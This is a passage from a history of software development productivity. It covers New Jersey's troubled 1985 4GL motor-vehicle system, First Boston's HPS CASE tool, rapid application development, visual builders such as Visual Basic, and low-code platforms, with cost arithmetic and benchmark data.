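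In a letter of 8 January 1985, four days after the licensing part had gone live, Price Waterhouse set out other ways to launch the system. By then it had written nearly all the programs, so changing the language meant rewriting some of them.

### The launch

Price Waterhouse installed the system in ten steps and finished on 24 June 1985. Once everything was running in July, the system responded slowly and could not support as many terminals as the division needed. By October, 1.4 million transactions were waiting to be entered into the database, and overtime was costing the state $160,000 a month, the Asbury Park Press reported. Michael Cole, the state's first assistant attorney general, wrote to Price Waterhouse that IDEAL was "grossly inadequate" for the job.

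Thousands of drivers waited longer for licences and registrations. For most of the backlog, though, the division had already taken payment and issued a valid document, and only the database was out of date. A police officer who looked up a car could therefore see old information. In early October the data centre finished a temporary program that searched the waiting transactions as well as the database when police made an enquiry. Joseph Bocchini, the committee's chairman and a former prosecutor, said driving records were taking at least six to eight weeks to reach the courts and judges were dismissing cases as a result.

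The improvised repairs caused new errors. When a driver's record would not come up, clerks in the local offices issued the document from the old system, and the new database never recorded it. The driver then got no renewal notice the next year, and each later transaction added another error. Attorney General Cary Edwards told a New Jersey Assembly (1986) hearing that October that the file held about a million errors affecting 400,000 people. It was growing by 50,000 to 60,000 a month, while staff could at first correct only about 5,000. The division was assigning 84 people to clear it over a year. It had also failed to issue about 150,000 licence suspensions, because the part of the system that handled violations did not work. Edwards expected that part to be running fully in December 1986, about 17 months after the launch.

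IDEAL did not cause all of these problems. Edwards thought the division had been in decline for 20 or 30 years. In one case unrelated to the language, a man's company bounced a cheque for $100, and the division sent his father a suspension notice for $10,000.

### Which programs went back to COBOL

Price Waterhouse accepted responsibility for repairing the system. By 8 October 1985 it had rewritten in COBOL the two major programs that updated registrations and titles, and about 20 of its staff were working on the remaining overnight programs, which were due by mid-November. No witness that day could say what share of the system would end up in COBOL. Singel said the firm was still measuring how much each conversion helped, and that some programs might never need to be converted.

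His method was to start with the programs that used the most machine time. In a typical system, he said, six overnight programs out of a hundred might use 90% of it. Cutting a two-minute program to one minute saves almost nothing, so he wanted to cut a ten-hour program to two hours. A three-minute program was better left in IDEAL, where it was easier to change.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a system has 100 programs of equal size, six of them use 90% of the machine time, and COBOL makes any program five times as fast. Rewriting only those six cuts the machine time to 0.1 + 0.9/5 = 0.28 of what it was. Rewriting the other 94 as well brings it down only to 0.20. Now suppose that a program takes four times as much work to write in COBOL as in IDEAL:

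| How the 100 programs are written | Programming effort | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| All in IDEAL | 100 | 1.00 |
| Six in COBOL, 94 in IDEAL | 118 | 0.28 |
| All in IDEAL, then six again in COBOL | 124 | 0.28 |
| All in COBOL | 400 | 0.20 |

The mixture keeps most of the saving in programming effort and most of the speed. Finding this out late adds only 6 units of programming effort in the example. Singel estimated that at least 70% of the work on the main system was still usable, largely because the detailed design did not depend on the language.

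The heavy cost came from running a system that did not work. A year of overtime at $160,000 a month comes to $1.9 million. If coding was 30% of the $6.5 million contract, it cost about the same amount, so even a language that made coding free would have saved barely enough to cover the overtime. The state could try to recover the money from Price Waterhouse as damages.

### ADR's reply

Farrelly defended the language and the decision to use it. He said that IDEAL had more than 600 customers and that ADR agreed it was the right tool for most of the system. But ADR had advised writing the busiest programs in COBOL, a common technique in large systems. He put their share at 10% to 20%, and said ADR first gave Price Waterhouse this advice in late September 1984.

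The other parties disputed this. Singel said ADR had never advised against the language, apart from the October remark about terminals. Cole reviewed the files and reported finding no advice from ADR that IDEAL could not handle the whole system. The clearest written evidence for ADR is a letter that Farrelly sent to the data centre on 19 February 1985, suggesting COBOL for some critical programs. By then most of the programs existed and the launch had begun, so the advice was of limited use. Farrelly also gave inconsistent accounts of a meeting in Kline's office in December 1984, saying first that ADR had raised COBOL there and later that he did not believe it had. He did say that ADR could not answer when the others asked whether IDEAL could handle the full volume.

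ADR's technical advice was sound, and Price Waterhouse eventually followed it. It is much less certain whether ADR gave the advice in time, and both companies had reputations to protect.

### Direct comparisons with COBOL

New Jersey had no COBOL version of its system to compare with the IDEAL one, so we can't tell from this case how much programming time IDEAL saved. Three studies from the late 1980s, by Misra and Jalics, Matos and Jalics, and Verner and Tate, compared 4GLs with COBOL directly. Their results varied so widely that the table gives the least and most favourable result for each measure.

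| 4GL compared with COBOL | Least favourable study | Most favourable study |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the program | 29% to 39% shorter | 11 to 22 times shorter |
| Development | from 15% faster to 90% slower | four to five times less effort |
| Running speed | 15 to 174 times slower | from 6 times faster to 4 times slower |

The less favourable results for code length and development time come from the same study, so in some cases programmers wrote about a third fewer lines and still took almost twice as long. This contradicts the rule of thumb behind Brooks's estimate for high-level languages, that programmers write about the same number of statements a year in any language. The rule holds only if programmers can express what they need in the language. A programmer who has to work around a gap in a 4GL can spend a day on a few lines.

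The most favourable result, a four- to fivefold reduction in effort, is about as large as the gain from the first compilers, but at most half of what Martin required of a 4GL. Compilers also reduced the effort for almost any program, whereas the results for 4GLs varied, which the researchers attributed to differences in what each 4GL could do. COBOL can handle any business problem, but a particular 4GL might not be able to handle the one at hand, or might do so without saving any time.

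Running speed varied just as much. At 174 times slower, a two-minute COBOL job would take nearly six hours. *An experimental analysis of the performance of fourth generation tools on PCs*, by Matos and Jalics, compares several 4GL tools with equivalent COBOL programs on thirteen small, separate functions. These include basic operations on database tables, such as selecting certain records or matching records in two tables, as well as finding and updating records. Such tests measure how long each operation takes on its own, but not what happens when a hundred clerks are running such operations at the same time, which was New Jersey's problem.

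### Fit and load

The county report at the start of this section is the kind of job 4GLs were made for. It reads a lot of records, changes none of them, and follows a pattern that the product's makers expected. If it runs 15 times slower than it would in COBOL, the manager gets her figures later in the day. If she runs it only once a month, the computer time probably still costs less than a programmer's time.

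A motor-vehicle system is different because slow programs delay each other. New Jersey had 5.2 million licensed drivers and six million registered vehicles, and its database received 323,000 enquiries a day, Edwards told a New Jersey Assembly (1986) hearing in April. If they all arrived in an eight-hour day, that would be about 11 a second. Meybohm said a simple registration look-up on the existing systems might take only three hundredths of a second of computer time. At that rate, 323,000 look-ups would keep one processor busy for about a third of the day. If a new language tripled the computer time for each look-up, they would need slightly more than the full eight hours. Requests would then arrive faster than the computer could answer them, and the queue would grow until requests slowed.

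Real enquiries are not all simple and do not arrive evenly, so the numbers are only a sketch. They show why a 4GL can seem adequate in a trial and then fail in service. Below the limit, a threefold penalty delays each clerk by a fraction of a second, but near it a few more terminals can lengthen the delay to minutes. Cheaper hardware had made the penalty unimportant for most compiled programs, but it still mattered here because the division had to serve the whole state at once on the computer it had.

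## Computer-aided software engineering at First Boston

A 4GL mostly saved work at the coding stage. In the 1980s other toolmakers tried to speed up design too, with products they called computer-aided software engineering (CASE). Front-end tools helped analysts draw and check design diagrams, code generators produced programs from a finished design, and integrated tools did both. *The Benefits of CASE* (Jones, 1991) lists suppliers' claims, which ranged from tenfold productivity gains to systems with no errors. Jones, a consultant at the British firm Butler Cox, put worldwide CASE sales at $750 million in 1990, nearly four times the 1987 level.

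The most closely measured case is First Boston, a New York investment bank that built its own integrated tool, High Productivity Systems (HPS).

### How the tool worked

HPS kept the design of every system in a repository, a database that all the bank's developers shared. Suppose the bank wants a system in which traders enter bond sales and the computer works out the commission. The work goes roughly like this:

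1. An analyst draws a diagram of the things the system must keep records on, such as clients, bonds and trades, and the links between them.
2. A developer defines each data field once, such as the client number, and lays out the trade-entry screen by placing fields on it.
3. The developer writes the commission calculation in the tool's own simple programming language, which the bank called a rules language.
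4. Code generators translate the screen and the rule into ordinary programs, for example C for the trader's personal computer and COBOL for the mainframe.
5. Months later, a developer working on client statements searches the repository for "commission", finds the rule and uses it again.

The bank called each stored screen, rule, report or field an object. Generating code saves labour much as a compiler does. Reusing an object can save more, because somebody has already designed, written and tested it. Reuse spreads one development cost over many projects, as packaged software spreads it over many buyers. But reuse works only if projects have needs in common and developers can find and trust each other's work.

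### Why the bank built its own

First Boston needed trading systems that ran around the clock on three kinds of computer: personal computers on the traders' desks, fault-tolerant minicomputers for the day's trades, and mainframes for accounts and history. Ordinary methods would have required a separate group of expensive specialists for each. Gene Bedell, who ran the bank's information systems, feared that the cost of building and maintaining such software would grow out of control. His staff tested the CASE tools on sale in 1986 and concluded that none could do the job or would be able to within the next few years.

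The bank therefore decided to write its own tool, so that developers could use one language for all three kinds of computer. In late 1986 it committed $65 million to the tool and to a new set of core trading systems, according to *Reuse and Productivity in Integrated Computer-Aided Software Engineering* (Banker and Kauffman, 1991). The cost later rose to as much as $100 million.

### Three pilots

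Banker and Kauffman first watched developers build three small applications with HPS. The rates in the table are about 40% lower than the raw rates, to allow for the planning and analysis that these pilots left out.

| Pilot | Developers | Function points | Effort | Function points per person-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales tracking | 1 | 373 | 6 weeks | 149 |
| Information system for executives | 7 | 1,509 | 918 hours | 175 |
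| Trader's workstation | a team | 1,389 | 502 hours | 272 |

These results are far above the 8 to 10 function points per person-month that consultants considered normal at large financial institutions, but nobody built the same applications by older methods for comparison. For the sales-tracking system, Banker and Kauffman asked seven of the bank's project managers and an outside consulting firm how long it would have taken without HPS. The managers estimated about ten weeks for a version that did less, at least four months for a minimal version on one kind of computer, and two years of effort for the full system. The consultants estimated two years even for a minimal version, or eight months with a 4GL. Depending on the estimate, the developer, who took six weeks, was between 1.7 and 17 times as fast.

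The people and tasks also favoured high productivity. The developer of the sales-tracking system worked from a finished specification. She reached her highest rate, 465 function points per person-month, on the last task before her holiday, and the researchers did not regard that as normal output. The team that built the trader's workstation had already written a version of it in a conventional language at another firm, so its members knew what they were making.

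The second pilot's developers estimated that coding the core of the application in COBOL would have taken four to five person-months. With HPS, they had the core working within two weeks of a five-week project that used 5.2 person-months in all. If they spread their effort evenly, the core took about two person-months, so by this rough comparison HPS slightly more than doubled their speed.

The researchers also measured reuse in the third pilot, the trader's workstation. They divided the number of places where the application used an object by the number of different objects the team had built, and called the result reuse leverage. An application that uses 40 newly built objects in 120 places has a leverage of 3, meaning its developers built a third of it from scratch. The trader's workstation had a leverage of 3.35. The team had built nearly all of the objects it used during the pilot, so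 this was reuse within one application.

### Twenty large projects

The second part of the study covered twenty real projects from the first two years of HPS, including systems for trade entry, cash management and securities inventory. Some were online systems, which respond while the user waits, and others were batch systems, which process many records in one run. The averages below give larger projects more weight.

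| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Online: function points per person-month | 32.1 (5 projects) | 135.4 (6 projects) |
| Batch: function points per person-month | 9.4 (8 projects) | 38.4 (1 project) |
| All: function points per person-month | 15.6 | 121.6 |
| Reuse leverage | 1.82 | 3.95 |
| Share of objects built new | 55% | 25% |

The overall rate rose almost eightfold in a year, partly because the mix of projects changed. Most projects in the first year were batch systems, and all but one in the second were online. Within each type the rate rose about fourfold, though the second-year figure for batch systems comes from a single project.

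Developers attributed the improvement mainly to having more objects in the repository and having learned how to find them. The tool had also improved. Its first version was good for laying out screens but handled batch work poorly, and the second added a facility for laying out reports.

Banker and Kauffman concluded that the pilots' results had not carried over to large projects. They wrote that no large project had reached the pilots' rates of more than 200, but one in their own data reached 287. The lowest rate was 4.2, for a batch system whose developers reused nothing. They excluded a 21st project as untypical because its output was very low after its specifications changed and work was interrupted. They also had to drop seven others that lacked records or documentation. If the badly documented projects were also badly run, the true averages were lower than reported.

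### How much of the gain came from reuse

Across the twenty projects, a 1% fall in the share of objects built new was associated with about 1.9% more function points from the same labour. By that figure, halving the share would nearly quadruple output.

That is more than reuse alone can explain. If a team builds half as many objects and reusing the rest takes no effort, its output per person only doubles. Something else must have gone along with reuse, possibly repetitive design. An application with forty similar enquiry screens scores many function points and uses the same objects throughout, but a COBOL programmer could also write it fairly quickly by copying.

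The bank also got less reuse between projects than it had hoped. The developer who first built an object owned it and was partly responsible for making it work in everyone else's applications, which few developers wanted. So developers encouraged each other to copy an object, change it slightly and rename it, which made the copier the owner of the new version. The repository then held several near-identical objects, and a correction to one did not reach the others. Later work by the same researchers found that developers tended to reuse their own objects or those of their teammates. According to *Factors Affecting Code Reuse*, a study of a large financial institution that was almost certainly First Boston, the organisation had supplied the technology for reuse but had not changed how it managed people. Banker and Kauffman suggested handing finished objects to an administrator, so that developers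 would not have to guarantee their own code for the whole bank.

### Did the tool pay for itself?

If the bank's old rate was 8 to 10 function points per person-month, the second year's 121.6 was a gain of 12 to 15 times. But the bank had not measured its productivity before 1987, and its managers only thought the consultants' range sounded right. If the old rate was instead 14, the average at IBM's own sites in 1983, the first year with HPS brought almost no gain.

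Seven managers who had run projects with the tool gave a much lower estimate of its effect. They thought traditional development would have taken 115% longer on average, which would mean HPS roughly doubled output. Their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 73 percentage points. They were guessing too, but they had direct experience of both methods.

The second-year projects also reused objects built by the first year's projects, so it is fairest to measure output over both years. Together the twenty projects delivered about 27,400 function points in 655 person-months, or 42 a month. At 9 a month they would have taken about 3,040 person-months, so the tool saved roughly 200 person-years, worth $20 million if a developer cost an assumed $100,000 a year. The bank had committed at least $65 million. That sum also covered the new systems, but the twenty projects used only about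 55 person-years of labour, or $5.5 million. The bank would have had to build at least three times as much software at this rate to recover the cost of the tool.

This leaves out any benefit from having the systems sooner, or at all, which was Bedell's main reason for the investment. It also leaves out maintenance, where the managers expected large savings. The researchers did not test whether those savings occurred or whether the software had fewer faults. They were also not wholly independent of the tool's makers, because Bedell and other executives of the company that by then sold HPS gave them access to the data.

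### Results at other companies

Few companies came close to First Boston's gains. Jones compared 320 projects that used CASE tools with 507 that did not. All the projects came from Butler Cox's members, most of them British. The CASE projects delivered nearly 10% fewer function points per person-month, although testers and users found about 10% fewer errors in them. They were also about a third larger and under slightly more time pressure, which may explain some of the lower productivity.

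Productivity differed by type of tool. The eight projects that used only analysis and design tools produced about 25% less per person-month than projects without CASE. The thirty that used code generators produced at least 55% more, with about a third fewer errors per function point. This fits a study by Lauber and Lempp, in which CASE made requirements and design more expensive but coding and testing cheaper, for a net saving of 9%. Diagrams take time to draw, and they save labour later only if the tool can turn them into code.

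Tools were expensive as well. Jones reproduced an American budget for 200 developers that came to about $6,500 per developer per year, including workstations and training, and valued a developer's time at about $50,000 a year. That adds 13% to the cost of each developer. Putting his productivity figures into the unit-cost formula from the first section gives:

| Use of CASE | Change in output per programmer | Change in unit cost |
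|---|---|---|
| Average CASE project | −10% | +26% |
| Project with a code generator | +55% | −27% |

The British results and the American prices may not match, but the gap between the two rows is too wide for that to matter much.

Some organisations did very well. Yorkshire Water, a British utility, believed it was delivering three times the function in half the planned time. But 70% of the members Jones surveyed had got less from CASE than they expected. He argued that the tools increase the benefits of a good development process but can't create one, so a department that designs badly will only produce bad designs more formally. Woodward's earlier study of 344 Butler Cox projects, *Trends in Systems Development Among PEP Members* (1989), found that modern tools and methods often went with lower productivity and more errors. He warned that he could not always separate cause from effect,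 and managers may well have saved the new tools for their most difficult projects.

Surveys of opinion were slightly more favorable. Myers asked CASE users and their managers how much they had gained, and for business systems the answers averaged 10%, with a maximum of 25%. Another study found gains of 40% on one project and 128% on another. Iivari (1995) wrote that research on whether CASE worked relied entirely on people's perceptions. That describes most of the research, but not the function-point counts from First Boston and Butler Cox.

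### Tools left on the shelf

Many companies that bought CASE tools made little use of them. Kemerer (1992) cited a study which found that, a year after their introduction, 70% of CASE tools and techniques were never used, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used, though not to capacity. Howard and Rai (1993), in *Promise and problems*, wrote to 2,740 information systems departments in the United States and found that companies had bought CASE very widely but had rarely made it part of everyday work. Among Butler Cox's members, 88% made some use of CASE, but the tools supported only 27% of the development workload.

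The learning period helps explain why. When programmers take up a new tool, their output usually falls at first, then slowly recovers and passes its old level. Suppose a team loses a fifth of its output for six months and then works 10% faster than before, the average gain in Myers's survey. It loses 1.2 months of output during the dip and needs a year at the higher speed to make that up. A manager who reviews the tool after twelve months sees a net loss and may cancel it. With a gain of 25%, the team would make up the loss after about five months of faster work.

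First Boston also started slowly. Managers there said a developer took about two months to become productive with HPS and about six months for the learning to level off. Yet the first year's batch projects, at 9.4 function points per person-month, did no better than the consultants' estimate for traditional methods. Those developers were learning the tool while its makers were still finishing it. The bank had committed too much money to give up after a year, and the large gains came in the second year.

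### Glass's review of new methods

In 1999 the software engineer and writer Robert Glass looked for evidence on seven kinds of improvement that people had promoted as breakthroughs, including CASE, 4GLs, structured programming techniques and object-oriented design. He found surprisingly few studies. Most of the measured gains in productivity or quality were between 5% and 70%, and they averaged about 20% to 25%.

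A 25% rise in output lowers unit cost by 20% if the tool is free. If the tool adds 13% to the cost of a developer, as in the American budget, the saving shrinks to about 10%.

Glass's average is a rough guide, since it mixes productivity with quality and combines opinion surveys with measured projects. A few results were far above the range, including the fourfold to fivefold gain in one 4GL study. The doubling of output that First Boston's managers estimated would also be above it. But Glass's other cases are a reason to be cautious about the highest numbers. Cleanroom, a method in which programmers verify their code by reasoning and leave all testing to others, raised productivity by 70% in two early studies, one with students and one with industrial laboratory staff. When ordinary programmers used it on a large production project, the productivity gain disappeared, although the code still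 had far fewer errors. At First Boston, too, the highest average rates came from small projects that the researchers had set up.

### What became of HPS

First Boston recovered some of its money by selling what it had built. In 1988 a rival investment bank, Kidder Peabody, bought the trading systems built with HPS, intending to adapt them to its own business. In 1990 First Boston and IBM set up a company, Seer Technologies, to sell both the systems and the tool. Seer did well for five years. Williams reported in *Being slow to shift strips Seer's gears* that its revenue passed $100 million in the 1995 financial year, with IBM as the main customer, and that it went public that July. Three quarters of losses followed, and by late August 1996 the share price had fallen 68% from its peak of $19.

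By then First Boston itself was using the tool less. According to WatersTechnology's *Traders No Longer See Seer As A Cure-All At First Boston*, the bank was equipping its trading floors with new software for Unix workstations that had little to do with HPS. The traders' desks had been one of the main reasons for building the tool.

In November 1998 the software company Level 8 agreed to take over Seer (Bekker, 1998, *A New Level for Level8*). It paid holders of the public shares $0.35 each, according to Tech Monitor, and renamed the tool AppBuilder. In October 2001 it sold AppBuilder to BluePhoenix Solutions for about $20 million (Level 8 Systems, 2001), a fraction of what First Boston had spent. Ten years later the Israeli company Magic Software bought it for $17 million (Prickett Morgan, 2011, *Profits Boom As Magic Software Snaps Up BluePhoenix AppBuilder Biz*). AppBuilder still generated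 mainframe programs from a stored design, and by then it also generated Java. Magic has since marketed it as a "low-code" platform, the current term for products that let developers build applications with little hand-written code.

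## Rapid application development, visual builders and low-code platforms

CASE tools automated parts of a project but mostly did not change the order of work. Analysts finished a specification, programmers built what it described, and users saw a working system only at the end, when a misunderstanding is most expensive to fix. In rapid application development (RAD), a small team instead builds the system in short cycles, shows each version to its future users and makes corrections along the way.

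Gottesdiener's *RAD Realities* (1995) traces rapid application development to the chemical company DuPont, where project manager Scott Shultz combined a code generator with repeated prototypes. His colleague Bucky Wallace started from the tools alone and aimed for a tenfold gain in productivity. He found that the gain would fall far short of that even if generating code took no time, and concluded that "the tools were not enough". James Martin, who had earlier predicted application development without programmers, popularised the approach in his 1991 book *Rapid Application Development*.

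### Martin's method step by step

The Hong Kong government's Digital Policy Office's *RAD Procedures Guide* divides a project into the same four stages as Martin. Suppose a wholesaler wants a system to record its customers and their credit limits:

1. **Requirements planning.** Managers, sales clerks and developers meet in workshops and agree which work and which data the system will cover. They write down its scope, cost and duration.
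2. **User design.** In further workshops, clerks and developers work out the records and sketch the screens. Developers build prototypes of the screens, the clerks try them, and the developers change them.
3. **Rapid construction.** A small team completes the design, generates as much of the code as it can, and tests each part with the clerks.
4. **Transition.** The team converts the old customer records, trains the clerks and installs the system.

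Construction runs inside a timebox, a period that nobody may extend. If the team falls behind, it drops the least important features. Wallace used timeboxes of 90 to 120 days, and a large system needed several of them.

A timebox makes a project's cost predictable, but it doesn't make software cheaper. Five people working for four months at $10,000 each per month cost $200,000, however much they finish. If they planned 200 function points and delivered 140, the project is on time and on budget, but each function point cost $1,429 instead of $1,000. *Rapid Application Development*, a set of teaching notes from Dalhousie University, warns that a RAD project may have to give up the lowest development cost, because buying ready-made components can cost more than building them.

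### What RAD projects achieved

RAD worked well in one of Gottesdiener's cases, at USA Group, a student-loan administrator in Indiana. In three and a half months, a team of five delivered the first part of a system for processing scholarship applications. They spent about six weeks on analysis and design, two on prototypes and six on development and installation. The seven people who would use the system were always available, and the developers already knew their tool, PowerBuilder. The project leader, Dawn Denman, warned others not to try RAD without complete commitment from users, or for a business that the team did not understand well. The article gives neither a function-point count nor an estimate for older methods, so the gain in output is unknown.

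Better measurements are scarce. *An examination of some software development effort and productivity determinants* (1996) used function points to compare projects at Texas Instruments and Electronic Data Systems, all built with integrated CASE tools. Productivity was significantly higher with RAD than with the traditional method, but the study could not confirm a difference between the tools. This supports Wallace's view that the way of working mattered more than the tool, although the study did not assign projects to the two methods at random. *Rapid application development (RAD)* (Beynon-Davies, Carne and colleagues, 1999) compared seven case studies after three years of research and still found little data on the subject.

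The method had more trouble on a system for paying farm subsidies in Wales. *The Utility of a Rapid Application Development (RAD) Approach* (Berger, Beynon-Davies and Cleary, 2004) is a study of that project, carried out while the system was being built. The budget was about £10 million, the core team had more than 50 people, and the system had to apply over 4,000 rules. Nearly 98% of the business requirements came from European legislation. The team could not drop a legally required feature to meet a deadline, so timeboxes were much less useful. Each scheme's manager also thought their own scheme should come first. The project began in March 2001 with a two-year plan and was still running in its third year, though an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease had taken away key staff.

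### One screen in three visual builders

RAD needed tools that let programmers change a screen almost as soon as users criticised it. In 1991, the year Martin's book came out, Microsoft released Visual Basic and Powersoft released PowerBuilder. Borland's Delphi followed in 1995. Before these tools, a programmer writing for Windows in C had to write code to create the window and respond to every mouse click.

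In Visual Basic, the wholesaler's customer-entry screen takes perhaps a quarter of an hour:

1. The developer drags two text boxes and a Save button onto a blank window, called a form.
2. In a list of properties, she names the boxes txtName and txtLimit and types the label for the button.
3. She double-clicks the button. Visual Basic opens an empty procedure that will run whenever a clerk clicks Save, and she fills it in.
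4. She presses a key to run the program, tries it, moves a box and runs it again.
5. She has Visual Basic produce a program file and installs it on the clerks' computers, along with a library that handles the drawing, typing and clicking.

The procedure might look like this, where `db` is the company's customer database:

```
Private Sub cmdSave_Click()
    If Val(txtLimit.Text) > 5000 Then
        MsgBox "A manager must approve this limit."
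    Else
        db.Execute "INSERT INTO Customers (Name, CreditLimit) " & _
            "VALUES ('" & txtName.Text & "', " & Val(txtLimit.Text) & ")"
    End If
End Sub
```

PowerBuilder removed most of that code. Its DataWindow let the developer pick a database table and some columns, and then drew the form. When a clerk saved, the DataWindow identified which records had changed and wrote the database commands. Delphi's forms resembled Visual Basic's, and a developer could also link each box directly to a database column. Delphi translated programs into machine instructions, so they ran faster than those from early versions of Visual Basic.

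These tools sped up only part of a project. O'Reilly's *Managing the Risks of RDLs*, an extract from Steve McConnell's book *Rapid Development*, warns that even the most powerful rapid-development language is unlikely to cut the whole schedule by as much as 25%. By the formula used earlier, if coding is 30% of the work, it would have to go six times as fast to save 25%.

### What completed projects show

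The longest run of evidence comes from the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), which collects records of finished projects from the companies that ran them. From these records, Lavazza, Morasca and Tosi (2018), in *An Empirical Study on the Factors Affecting Software Development Productivity*, selected 989 new systems and 1,570 enhancements of existing systems. The table gives their median productivity rates, converted to function points per person-month at 160 hours a month, with the number of projects in brackets.

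| Main language or tool | New systems | Enhancements |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Access | 68 (24) | too few |
| Lotus Notes | 36 (16) | too few |
| Visual Basic | 23 (145) | 12 (132) |
| Java | 16 (114) | 12 (271) |
| COBOL | 10 (174) | 11 (306) |
| C# | 7 (22) | 13 (30) |

On new systems, Visual Basic projects delivered 2.3 times as much as COBOL projects. Access, a desktop database with its own screen and report builder, did far better than either. The median Access project was larger than the median COBOL project but took about a fifth of the hours.

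Visual Basic's lead over COBOL shrank to 7% on enhancements, too small to be statistically significant. This smaller lead reduces the total saving. Suppose a COBOL system costs 100 to build and, at Shape of Code's ratio, 81 to maintain. If Visual Basic's construction and enhancement rates apply to these two costs, the total falls from 181 to about 119, a saving of 34%, compared with 57% on construction alone.

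Even 34% may overstate the tool's effect, since the projects differed in other ways. Engineering systems had a median rate four times that of banking systems, and the banking median was almost identical to COBOL's. If banks contributed many of the COBOL projects, part of COBOL's low rate reflects the difficulty of banking systems. C# had the lowest rate on new systems (last row of the table), even though Microsoft sold it with a form designer much like Visual Basic's. Lavazza and colleagues suggested that teams used Access for simpler jobs and C# for more complex ones.

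Companies submit their records voluntarily, so the sample probably over-represents well-organised ones. Lavazza and colleagues left out systems below 50 function points, which excludes many small departmental applications. The enhancement figures measure the part of a system that a change touches, so a small correction can count for as much as a new function. Companies also measure hours differently. In 2013 Capers Jones, an American consultant with his own collection of projects, put Visual Basic at 13 function points a month and COBOL at 6. The ISBSG averages were 22 and 15, so the two sources disagree on the relative gap between the languages as well as on the rates.

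The records also show no rise in output over time. While companies were adopting visual tools, the median for new systems fell from 19 function points a month (up to 1996) to 17 (afterwards), and the median for enhancements fell from 18 to 12. Lavazza and colleagues think software became harder to write, for example because of security requirements that function points do not count. The medians could also have fallen because different companies sent data in the later years. A comparison of 497 projects that used CASE tools with 851 that did not also found no significant difference in output.

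### Where visual builders ran into trouble

The customer-entry screen shows several of the weaknesses. A clerk who enters the name O'Brien gets an error, because the database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name. This error might never appear in a prototype shown to three users.

The approval rule is a bigger problem. The £5,000 limit is in the code behind one button on one screen. If clerks can also create customers from the order screen, the developer has probably copied the rule there, and a third copy may be in a program that imports records from a subsidiary. When the company raises the limit to £10,000, someone has to find every copy. The builders allowed other designs, but double-clicking a button and typing the code there was easiest. The Welsh developers avoided the problem by keeping the subsidy rules in a separate store, where the department's staff could change them without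 editing the Java code.

The usual design, in which each clerk's computer fetched data straight from a central database, performed poorly with many users. Suppose the order screen loads the full list of 20,000 customers, at 200 bytes each. That is 4 megabytes, which a typical office network of the mid-1990s, running at 10 megabits a second, carried in about three seconds. If 100 clerks open the screen at the same time, the network needs more than five minutes. New Jersey's 4GL system had broken down under load in a similar way. The size of a system seems to have been less of a problem. Among the ISBSG's Visual Basic projects, a system ten times as large took only about 7.5 times the effort.

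Users of Visual Basic also depended on Microsoft, which replaced the language in 2002 with Visual Basic .NET. The new version could not run existing programs unchanged, and Microsoft's conversion tool left developers with a lot to fix by hand. Microsoft ended regular support for Visual Basic 6, the last classic version, in 2005, despite a petition from thousands of developers, and ended extended support in 2008. The old programs still ran because Microsoft kept the library they needed in Windows, but their owners had to either pay for a rewrite that added no new functions or rely on tools that no longer received fixes. COBOL users did not face this risk because the language had a public standard and many suppliers.

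Cheap development also produced more applications. Butler Cox Foundation's *The Effective Use of System Building Tools* (1985) models this effect in an imaginary computing department. With faster tools and the same number of systems, the department spends 24% less after five years. If it keeps all its developers and they build nearly four times as many systems, its total cost rises more than two and a half times, mainly because it has more to run. The cost per function point falls in both cases. The model covers only systems that the department knows about. It leaves out, for example, an Access database that an accountant builds for herself, which appears in no budget until she leaves and someone else has to maintain it because the month-end figures depend on it.

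### Low-code platforms

Low-code platforms brought visual builders into the web browser and put the finished applications on a central server. A developer defines a customer table, and the platform produces screens for listing and editing customers. The developer adds an approval rule by drawing a diagram. The platform then runs the application, stores its data and manages logins. Central hosting lets a computing department see what staff have built. It also ties the company more closely to the vendor, because on many platforms an application can't run anywhere else.

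The platforms' makers hoped that staff outside computing departments, so-called citizen developers, would build their own applications. According to ADTmag's *Survey Indicates 'Citizen Developer' Security, Data Risks* (2017), 73% of 508 IT managers saw a risk to data accuracy and 69% a risk to security. Three quarters also thought a low-code platform was the answer, but the survey was sponsored by Appian, which sells one.

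The best-known controlled comparison used professional developers. Varajão, Trigo and Almeida, in *Low-code Development Productivity*, had one experienced developer build the same application with each of three tools: Django, a framework for hand-written Python; OutSystems, a low-code platform; and Genio, a platform that needs almost no code. The application managed projects and tasks for three kinds of user. A researcher watched each developer and recorded the work on video. Afterwards each developer made a set of changes he had not known about, such as allowing several people to share a task and adding two pages of progress figures. A Portuguese thesis, *Produtividade no desenvolvimento de software*, gives the hours for the first two tools:

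| Hours | Django | OutSystems | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the 17 functions | 22.8 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Setup, testing and other work | 15.6 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Whole application | 38.4 | 11.9 | 3.2 |
| Later changes | 9.6 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Login and logout took the OutSystems developer no time, because the platform creates them with every new project. Almost half of the 26-hour difference came from setup and other work outside the functions themselves. A larger application would spread the setup over more functions, so the ratio would probably be nearer to 2.7. With Genio, the gain over Django was about tenfold. Two researchers checked the results for errors and missing features and found only small differences in quality, which did not change the ranking.

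The experiment had only one developer per tool, so differences between people could account for part of the gap, as Varajão and colleagues acknowledge. The ISBSG records suggest that productivity normally varies widely. Among COBOL projects, its standard deviation equals its mean, so two COBOL projects could easily differ threefold with no change of tool. Those projects also differed in their tasks, which the experiment held constant, so the experiment is better evidence than that comparison implies. It still needs repeating with more developers. The task was a standard management application of the kind these platforms suit best, and small enough for one person to build in a week.

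A company can get similar gains from a tool made for its own kind of system, as First Boston had hoped to do. Modeling Languages, a website about software design, reports that one firm created its own visual language for web-based business applications and found it more than five times as productive as ordinary programming.

If coding is 30% of the cost of a system, making it 3.2 times as productive cuts the total by 21%. Licences offset some of that saving, because they usually cost more for low-code than for hand-written systems, according to IEEE Computer Society's *The Productivity Debate* (2023). Suppose a hand-written system costs $100,000, and a low-code platform saves $21,000 of that but has a licence costing $40,000 a year. A company that builds one application spends more on the licence in the first year than it saves. A company that builds ten pays $4,000 a year for each, so the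 saving on construction covers the licence for about five years. The consultancy Thoughtworks' *Low-code platforms* (2018) advised caution about claims of lower cost and rejected the idea that low-code removes the need for skilled developers.

### Building an application from a description

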